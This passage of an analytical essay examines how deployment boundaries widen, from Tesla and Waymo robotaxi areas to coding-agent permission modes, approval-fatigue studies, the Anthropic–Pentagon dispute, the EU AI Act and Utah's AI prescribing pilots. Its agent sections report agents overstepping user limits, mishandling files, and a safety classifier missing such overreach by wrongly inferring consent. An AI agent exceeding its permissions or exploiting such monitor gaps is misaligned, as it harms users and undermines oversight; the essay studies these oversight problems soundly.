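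Tesla expanded its Houston robotaxi service area tenfold in one step in October 2026, from about 25 square miles to 254 (IT之家, 2026, *造型像火箭！特斯拉休斯顿Robotaxi服务范围扩至10倍，面积是Waymo的5倍*). The new outline looked like a rocket, probably in honour of the city's space centre. Tesla had only 34 cars to cover the area, according to *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026), which compares the outline to a phallic map that Tesla drew in Austin in 2025. In November, Tesla opened in San Antonio, its eighth city, with 274 square miles, compared with Waymo's 59 (Schock, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*).

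A company that added streets as its evidence came in would be unlikely to end up with a service area shaped like a rocket, though Tesla may have checked a larger area and drawn the rocket inside it. Part of the map may also be decorative. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*, the creator of Robotaxi Tracker, a website that follows these services, says that the Houston map includes places downtown that Tesla will not serve. A map that overstates the area is unlikely to hurt anyone, but if the published boundary differs from the one in the software, outsiders cannot use the map to check premise 4.

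Federal regulators have looked more at the vehicles and how they drive than at where they are allowed to operate. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes an audit, opened the day Cybercab service began, of how Tesla certified a car without conventional controls. The agency recorded that Tesla planned to expand gradually to more vehicles and locations. In October it began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's taxis speed in school zones, described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The petitioner's evidence is three links to video footage.

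### Why a clean record does not carry over

The usual argument for extending a service to a new district is that it has driven a long way without a serious crash. A short calculation can show how much this record proves about safety there.

If serious crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*). The 95 per cent upper bound on *r* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is ln(20)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. At any higher rate, a fleet driving *n* miles would have at least one serious crash more than 95 per cent of the time.

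A fleet with no serious crashes in 100 million miles therefore has an upper bound of 3 serious crashes per 100 million miles. Suppose only 2 million of those miles were driven in a district the company added last month. For that district alone, the bound is 3 per 2 million miles, or 150 per 100 million, which is 50 times higher. The new district might be safe, or even safer than the old ones, but the fleet's record there can't yet rule out a crash rate far above the overall bound.

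Some of the evidence from the old area carries over. If the engineers could show that a mile in the new district is at most twice as dangerous as a mile in the old area, the clean miles in both places would put an upper bound of about 6 per 100 million miles on the new district's rate. Nearly all the improvement, from 150 to 6, comes from assuming that the districts are alike. That assumption may be safe for a suburb with the same wide streets and traffic lights, but a district with trams, steep hills or many school buses would need its own evidence. Before extending the area, the company must satisfy the DMV in California but can make the decision itself in Texas.

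By mid-October Tesla's Houston taxis had driven about 226,000 miles on their own, according to IT之家. Even if they had no serious crashes, the upper bound on the serious crash rate would be about 13 per million miles. They drove all of those miles before the service area was extended, in about a tenth of the present area. Tesla customers' cars have used similar software all over Houston, but with a driver ready to correct it, so their record is evidence about the software and the driver together.

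No company could meet a strict version of this test. Driving in the United States causes about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need some 250 million miles without a death to show with the same confidence that it does no worse. It cannot drive that far in a district before opening there. Companies therefore also rely on simulation, test drives with a person at the wheel, and minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure. This evidence is reasonable, but some of it no longer applies after a software update or in a new district.

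### The case for widening in steps

Waymo's record is the best evidence that a deployer can widen its boundary gradually without doing more harm. The company reported that, over 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. It extended its operating areas several times over that period, and the advantage did not disappear. According to eWeek, it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026 and aims for a million.

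Delaying expansion also has a downside. Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organisations for blind people supported Waymo's latest extension in California. If the cars really are that much safer than human drivers, keeping them out of a county leaves its residents with more drunk and distracted drivers. Farmers who lived in the free-fire zones got no comparable benefit from them.

One objection is that the deployer keeps the record. Waymo calculated the 91 per cent figure itself, although it must also report crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of the count. Tesla's figures have drawn more criticism. Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter to NHTSA that Tesla may receive no data from a crash severe enough to destroy the car's communications, so the safety figures for its driving software may leave out some of the worst crashes.

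A fleet-wide average can also hide a fault that appears only in certain places. Waymo's cars have repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses. The company completed a software fix in November 2025, but NHTSA says most of the incidents happened afterwards, according to CBT News. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so the fault hardly affects the crash rate. The fault would matter more in a suburb with many school bus routes than in central San Francisco.

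It is also hard to know how much difference the permits make. California approved all four of Waymo's areas, which could mean the company asked only when it was ready, or the agencies seldom refuse. Waymo has also been cautious where it doesn't need a permit for each district. In October its area in Houston was 49 square miles, about a fifth the size of Tesla's, although the same state law applied to both companies. Waymo could abandon that caution in Texas whenever it chose, but in California it would need the DMV's approval to go beyond its permitted area.

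## Permissions for AI agents and general-purpose models

A developer can widen an AI agent's permissions by clicking "don't ask again". Unlike a taxi company in California, the developer needs nobody's approval, and often nobody else notices. Coding agents are the best place to study this because they have many users and their suppliers can count what those users approve.

### How people declare an agent's context

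In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, two kinds of setting define what the agent may do. The sandbox mode determines what it can technically reach, such as which folders it can write to and whether it can use the network. The approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. In one common set-up, Codex changes files in the project folder on its own and asks before doing anything beyond it. A user can also switch to full access, which has the word "danger" in the name of its sandbox setting and removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

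Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can write rules that allow a particular command, forbid it, or make the agent ask first. Anthropic explains that the program around the model enforces these rules, not the model. Telling the model to leave a folder alone works only if the model obeys, whereas a rule limits what the model can do, like the metal stop on the gun in the fenced strip.

Limits for other agents often concern money and messages. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) sorts everyday actions into four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. A spending limit might let an agent pay bills of up to 50 euros but require it to ask before paying larger ones.

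Premise 5 concerns how people change the limits. Agents sometimes overstep limits that nobody has changed, but that is a failure of premise 4.

### Limits inside limits

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which describe how the companies' models should behave, use the same order of permissions. The supplier sets the outer limits, the company that deploys the agent can adjust its behaviour and set narrower limits within them, and the user can do the same within what that company allows.

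According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, Claude Code never approves certain actions automatically, whatever the mode. Rules forbidding an action also apply in every mode, including the one that skips approval. A company's administrators can choose the mode in which employees' sessions start. OpenAI similarly restricts what its own staff can do with Codex. The settings published in its *Running Codex safely* allow only two sandbox modes, so employees cannot choose full access. Its network policy lets Codex connect to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

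This arrangement supports premise 4 better than most military orders do, because a user can't cross the company's limit just by deciding to. But it restrains only people who have someone above them, and whoever sets a limit can still change it. A freelance developer working alone is both the company and the user, so only the supplier's limits still apply.

### From approving to monitoring

The largest set of data on how users move these limits comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among experienced users the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from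 when the agent starts until it stops.)

Anthropic thinks people still supervise agents as they gain experience, but in a different way. Beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

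The approval figures are solid, but the evidence that users monitor the agent is weaker. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners. In the 91 per cent of turns where experienced users don't intervene, the data don't show whether they are watching. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code initially asks for approval by default, so some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users discovering a setting they would have preferred from the start.

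Monitoring also works only for actions that someone can stop or undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions were irreversible in a separate sample of almost a million, taken from software that other companies had built on its models. That is a small share, but it amounts to about 8,000 actions. In the same data, humans were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to make these estimates and found that it tended to overstate human involvement.

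### Earned trust or fatigue

When users approve more, that is at least some evidence for widening the agent's permissions if the reason is that it has worked well for them, but not if the reason is that they are tired of being asked.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The reviewers approved 28 per cent of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42 per cent in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than trust does, since a reviewer with growing trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. That view of trust seems too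 strict, because people normally check a colleague's work less once they have good reason to trust it. The researchers also did not measure whether the agents' code had improved, so their data fit either explanation.

People take account of risk when asked about it directly. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82 per cent were more willing to approve an action in an isolated environment, and 69 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files. However, a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee thought clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Salerno and colleagues warn suppliers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, because it may only be fatigue.

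*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which differences between developers explained about 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between kinds of task explained only 2 per cent. The task should have mattered much more if developers were matching permissions to risk. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Even among those who carefully reviewed most of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved some kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing code does not replace checking actions, because an action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the code.

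Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample was not representative and the developers reported their own habits, so these figures are better for comparing groups than for estimating how common carelessness is.

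Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test of people's vigilance. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew was a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Nothing about the agent had changed in an hour or two to justify that drop, although a tester who had seen 50 harmless requests had some reason to expect another.

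Still, fatigue can't be the main explanation for this result, because more than four-fifths of the testers approved the command even when they were fresh. Some may have been careless because the code wasn't theirs, and others may not have understood the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 in which the approval request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In 80 of the reports, the user had turned on automatic approval.

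Deciding permissions in advance, when people are less tired, did not help them block unrequested actions in a study by Yan. Each of the 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which the user had not requested. Some participants approved each action as it came up, while others first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action. The rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower among those who wrote rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed those decisions, and they mostly said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133.

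Both explanations are probably right, and they are hard to separate in one person's behaviour. But even when an agent has earned trust, its record is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. By the calculation used above for taxis, 500 harmless commands in a row show only that the rate of harmful ones is probably below 0.6 per cent. An agent that runs 200 commands a day could stay below that rate and still do something harmful almost every day. The developer may then give the agent the same freedom on a new project, where a mistaken command could delete customers' records instead of a test file.

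### The supplier changes the default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. In this mode a separate model, called a classifier, checks actions that might do damage and is meant to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In October Anthropic announced that it was extending the default to most of its Claude apps. Users who had never opened the settings went from approving individual actions to approving very few, though the actions the classifier lets through still count as autonomous.

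Anthropic's reason was that manual approval had largely stopped working. Users approved 97 per cent of requests, a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approval, and nearly half of active users had written rules that in effect let the agent run almost any command. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

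Judged by premise 5, this widening had better support than most, because Anthropic tested the new arrangement against the old one before switching. No government ran such a test before loosening the rules over Iraq. The change also tightened the limits for some users. Auto mode sets aside very broad permission rules, and it adds a check for anyone who moves from the mode that skips approval.

But the comparison was with tired or inattentive people, which is a low standard. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier had missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent did more than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who had reviewed every action carefully,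 and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Anthropic also ran or paid for the tests itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result. By its own figures, companies' auto-mode users complete about 25 per cent more code changes.

Users can still change the boundary that the classifier applies. By default, it trusts only the project the agent is working on. A user can add the company's storage, internal services or other projects with a short entry in a settings file, without providing evidence about what the agent might do there.

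OpenAI offers a similar option called Auto-review, although the user remains the default reviewer. When Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it, considering what the user intended and what damage the action could do. OpenAI gives productivity as one reason, writing that a team of agents "cannot halt production every few minutes" to wait for permission. Waiting does slow agents down, but that has no bearing on whether it is safe for them to proceed without asking the user.

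### A dispute over the outer limit

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to remove limits that Anthropic had set on its use of Claude. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that summarises the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. In January Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

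On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, a finding that lets the department bar a product from its systems and from its contractors' work on them. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department had a reasonable case for objecting to a supplier's veto. Unlike a software company, a government answers to voters, Congress and the courts. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work during an operation. The department worried that Anthropic might enforce its views through the software as well as the contract, and a court later found that it "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the department considered authorised. The same risk would worry any deployer that depends on a model it can't inspect or rebuild.

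Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Associated Press) that Anthropic was concerned its products could be used for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. A supplier is well placed to know how its model fails. Existing law leaves an armed force to set most of the limits on its autonomous weapons, so replacing Anthropic's prohibition with "lawful use" would have let the department set nearly all of those limits itself.

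Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different laws. In August a judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" against the company (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. The question was whether the department could exclude Claude, not whether anyone should use it to guide weapons.

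According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

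Anthropic kept its limits, but they did not prevent the department from using another supplier's model for the same purposes. A supplier's limit restrains a large customer only if the customer has no good alternative or the alternatives have the same limit. Other suppliers have now seen that a company can suffer for refusing.

### Developers' limits on themselves

When AI developers use their own models, the supplier and the deployer are the same company. As Anthropic's employees gave Claude Code more independence between August and December 2025, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A rising success rate, unlike fatigue, is a good reason to intervene less, but a completed task may still have included an action nobody wanted.

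The companies' most important limits on themselves concern whether to build a more capable model at all. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped the commitment to pause on its own, arguing that one careful developer's pause would leave less careful ones in the lead. This could be true, but it provides no evidence that training a more capable model had become safer, which premise 5 would require. The argument also weakens any similar promise in the future, because there will nearly always be a competitor.

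In autumn 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and introduced stricter rules for containing them. A company that controls its own boundary can do this much faster than a regulator could, but it can also decide by itself when to end the pause.

### "Intended purpose" in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires an AI system's supplier, which it calls the "provider", to declare the system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documents, including the particular context and conditions of use. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes this purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

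Suppose a company buys a general-purpose assistant to draft emails and then uses it to rank job applicants. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, so the company would have to manage the system's risks, document how it works, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before using it. The original supplier would have to provide information to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Under Article 26, even a deployer that uses a high-risk system as intended must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs.

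This comes closer to premise 5 than the permission settings do, because the deployer has to produce new evidence before it moves to riskier uses. But none of these duties applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the part of the Act that contains them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. For uses such as recruitment, the duties will start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Other high-risk systems have until 2028. Before December 2027, the company that ranks applicants with its email assistant does not become a provider under Article 25, though laws on data protection and discrimination still apply.

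The Act's prohibitions apply sooner, and they bind deployers whatever purpose the supplier declared. Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. They cover systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

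Even once Article 25 applies, many kinds of widening will fall outside it. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the gun in the fenced strip. It also classifies systems largely by their purpose and much less by how freely they act. A company that lets its agent send routine invoice payments instead of only drafting them gives it far more power to do harm, but the Act does not classify the agent as high-risk in either case.

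## Why boundaries widen, and what has kept them in place

A deployer that gains from a larger context while others bear part of the harm has a reason to draw the boundary too wide, even if it is honest and well informed. A company whose AI agent pays invoices saves its clerks' time, but if the agent pays the wrong firm, the supplier still waiting for the money bears some of the cost. An army that declares a free-fire zone has a similar incentive with far higher stakes, because it gains freedom to fire and many of those killed are farmers.

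### Who pays for a larger context

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Let *x* be the size of the context, such as the number of districts a service covers. The deployer's benefit is 100*x* − 5*x*², which levels off because the most profitable districts come first. The harm is 5*x*², which rises faster with each added district because the later ones are harder.

A deployer that bears all the harm maximises 100*x* − 10*x*². It gains from extending the context as long as 100 − 20*x* is above zero, so it stops at *x* = 5. A deployer that bears only a fifth of the harm maximises 100*x* − 6*x*² and stops at about 8.3, where the total harm is nearly three times as great. In general, a deployer that bears a share *s* of the harm stops at *x* = 10/(1 + *s*).

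| Share of harm the deployer bears | Size it chooses | Benefit | Harm | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 375 | 125 | 250 |
| Half | 6.7 | 444 | 222 | 222 |
| A fifth | 8.3 | 486 | 347 | 139 |
| None | 10 | 500 | 500 | 0 |

The deployer that bears a fifth of the harm can go from 5 to 8.3 without lying about anything. It gains 67 by doing so and adds 178 to the harm that other people bear.

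A settled boundary can also widen again when the service becomes more valuable, even if the safety of the context hasn't changed. If the benefit rises to 120*x* − 5*x*², the deployer that bears all the harm moves its boundary from 5 to 6, while the one that bears a fifth of the harm moves its boundary from 8.3 to 10.

Real deployers rarely know their own curves, and the harm may fall on people whom nobody counts. But the model suggests one reason taxi companies have sometimes been more careful than armed forces. A taxi company can lose its permit and its customers after one bad crash, so it bears a larger share of the harm than the commanders who declared zones in Quang Ngai did.

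### Fifteen small steps

Few deployers go from 5 to 8.3 in one step. The army with the fenced strip might extend its gun's limits by 5 per cent, find that nothing went wrong, and do the same the next year. Each request seems small relative to the limits then in force, but after fifteen extensions the strip is 416 metres wide instead of 200, or 2.08 times its original width. The first extension adds 10 metres and the last adds about 20, although each is a 5 per cent increase. If the limit is a radius instead of a width, the area becomes more than four times as large.

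Errors of judgement add up in the same way. Suppose that when an inspector finds the new ground as safe as the old, the finding is right 95 per cent of the time. If the fifteen judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

Widening a boundary in small steps is reasonable, since a mistake about 10 metres of ground does less harm than a mistake about 200. The problem is comparing each step only with the one before. The army could compare the whole strip with the ground it originally surveyed, and order a full new survey whenever the total growth passed 20 per cent. Under that rule, the fourth extension would trigger a survey.

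### When nothing goes wrong

Each year without an accident makes the next extension of the boundary easier to approve. The best-known account of how this happens is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to erode the rings at all, but engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal the joint, and the shuttle kept flying. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers studied it and accepted that too. The night before Challenger's last launch, several of them warned that the weather was too cold for the rings. They could not prove this from their data,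 and managers overruled them.

Vaughan called the process the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures. They analysed each anomaly, filed the reports, and gradually came to treat former warning signs as normal. In the practical drift over northern Iraq, by contrast, units quietly stopped following a written rule. The NASA case is a closer match for a failure of premise 5 because the accepted standard itself moved, with signatures at each step.

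Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan made too much of culture and too little of power. He thought managers under pressure to launch had overridden engineers who knew better. The final night fits his view, but the previous four years fit hers better, because people with no wish to take risks had repeatedly agreed that the shuttle was safe to fly.

Hindsight is a harder problem for the theory, because researchers study the organisations that had disasters and seldom those that accepted an oddity for twenty years and were right to. Vaughan's idea explains how a bad boundary can come to look sound, but it does not help identify one in advance. The calculation used for taxis helps a little. The shuttle had flown 24 times without being lost, but that record was far too short to justify much confidence, since it ruled out only a loss rate above about 12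 per cent per flight.

### Six ways to hold a boundary

Approval by an outside body mainly protects premise 5, because someone other than the deployer decides whether the evidence is good enough. California's vehicle permits are the best example among the cases so far. Approval fails when the approver comes to depend on the deployer for information, staff or political support, a problem economists call capture.

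The Boeing 737 MAX shows how an approver can fail to notice that a boundary has widened. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the airliner's certification to Boeing employees. The aircraft had a program, MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's approval. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, a 2019 international review found that the regulator had received only fragmented information about these changes.

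Fixing an evidence threshold in advance also protects premise 5, because it keeps people from choosing the standard after seeing the results. Officials had to admit they couldn't meet Lord Williams's test for the Iraqi no-fly zones, but he then accepted a weaker claim. A threshold therefore needs someone who can refuse to lower it. It also has to measure the right thing.

When a permission expires, somebody has to look again at premise 3, since the context may have changed. Expiry also means that the permission ends if nobody acts. In June 2015 the legal authority the US government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk expired, and Congress replaced it with a law that ended the bulk collection. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 also lapses each year unless the president renews it, but presidents were still renewing it 45 years later. The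 outcomes probably differed partly because the president uses the emergency powers he renews, whereas Congress, which had to act on the phone records authority, did not run the programme.

Physical and software locks protect premise 4. They work when no judge or inspector is available, and a tired employee can't get an exception by arguing. For example, a company's administrators can stop staff from running a coding agent with full access. But a lock doesn't restrain people who hold the key or can turn to another supplier, as the Pentagon could in its dispute with Anthropic. Locks don't support premise 3, because a metal stop keeps the gun within its arc whether or not a child is standing there.

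Public records let outsiders check premises 4 and 5. Britain's monthly figures for southern Iraq let people compare the bombing with the threats, but they came out after the bombing, and nobody had to act on them. Photographs of the yellow blocks in Gaza had no more effect. Records are most useful to a regulator or court that can act on them.

Liability changes the deployer's incentive by raising its share of the harm. In the invented example, raising that share from a fifth to a half moves the boundary back from 8.3 to 6.7. This gives the deployer a reason to check premise 3 before declaring a context safe, just as the European Court's ruling on the Turkish minefield gave armies a reason to keep mines off grazing land. But that ruling came after the boy had lost his leg. Many victims never learn who was responsible or cannot afford to sue, and those in another country's war zone rarely have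 a court to go to.

An emergency exception can undo any of these safeguards if the deployer decides what counts as an emergency. The 2025 American memo on mines, for instance, lets commanders judge whether circumstances are exceptional. Such an exception would be less dangerous if it ended automatically after a few days and an outside body then reviewed how the deployer had used it.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescribing

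In October 2026 Utah applied all six devices to a single permission. On 5 October Nolla Health, a start-up, began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, a local news report, patients pay $4.99, answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. The system analyses the photographs and recommends a treatment, and patients check in every week.

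The declared context is narrow. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* limits the system to mild, low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as azelaic acid, and bars it from prescribing pills. The system must block anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne, or hand them over to a human. Premise 1 looks fairly safe here, because the most likely result of a mistake is irritated skin or a few weeks of ineffective treatment.

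Physician review loosens as the number of patients grows. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For roughly the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. The state's general description of its pilots lists weekly reviews and then monthly samples of at least 10 per cent. It also requires two physicians, not one, to approve each prescription in the first stage.

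According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company that reaches the hundredth patient must still apply to advance. It has to show that physicians agreed with the system at least 95 per cent of the time and that the system missed none of its "hard stops", the conditions that should block a prescription. If a patient is severely injured, the company must report it within 24 hours, and every prescription goes back to full physician review.

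Nolla can't change the context alone, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires written consent from the company, the office and the state's licensing division for any change to the approved plan. The company's terms of service may not limit its liability for harm that the system causes. The permission ends after 12 months. A company can ask for at most two 12-month extensions before the ordinary rules return, according to the office's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*.

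The evidence for the first loosening is the weakest part. If physicians would agree with a system only 90 per cent of the time in the long run, there is still about a 6 per cent chance that they would agree with it in at least 95 of 100 cases. A system that misses no hard stops in 100 cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 3 per cent. The state asks for a good record "across hundreds of cases", which a stage of 100 patients cannot supply unless some patients count more than once. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests would greatly reduce the uncertainty if the cases resemble the live ones, but the evidence comes from the company itself.

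### What happened in the earlier pilot

Utah's first prescribing pilot has run longer and tested the devices harder. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to process refills of doctors' prescriptions for about 190 medicines. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the board's role was advisory. It also said that sending such a letter outside a public meeting sidestepped the purpose of the state's open-meetings law.

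The state had a good argument about the immediate danger, but the episode also showed how little power the doctors had. The artificial intelligence office and the licensing division must both sign each agreement, but they belong to the same Department of Commerce, and one of the office's stated aims is to foster innovation. The department says it has no financial interest in any company's success, and nothing suggests otherwise, but an approver can still want its own programme to succeed. It may also rely on the applicant's data. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic's comparison of its AI with physicians in 500 urgent care cases, which showed a 99.2 per cent match, helped inform Utah's decision to approve the company.

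Later changes tightened the limits. Doctronic was originally due to leave the first stage after 250 refills in total. The revised agreement requires 250 refills within each group of medicines, plus the state's approval. This corrects a mistake in the original rule, because 250 safe refills of blood pressure tablets are poor evidence about thyroid medicine, just as a taxi's record in one district is poor evidence about a new district. The state also removed two drugs from the list, and the medical board now has a working group that comments on new proposals.

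The results so far are hard to judge. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests that patients made from January to September. Doctronic reports 97 per cent agreement with doctors and no harm to patients. Ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, are checking the company's figures for the state. Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI in 13 of the renewals that the clinicians flagged for safety concerns.

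Nonalgorithmic also cites an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that identifies a gap in the software locks. Public documents do not show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results, which are needed to use some of the medicines safely. A rule that stops a refill after an abnormal blood test cannot work if the program never receives the result. The same article found that Doctronic's terms capped damages and sent disputes to private arbitration. Nolla's later agreement bans limits on liability, which looks like an improvement.

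Federal control over both pilots is uncertain. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

Pressure to widen Nolla's context appeared in its first week. Fadul told KSL that he hoped to treat patients from the age of 13 if the data were good, and that he saw promise in conditions such as influenza and urinary tract infections. Nolla is also exploring birth control. Fadul made the change of age conditional on evidence, as premise 5 requires, but data on acne in adults would provide very little evidence about influenza, where the patient may be seriously ill by the next weekly check-in.

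### When a tight boundary does harm

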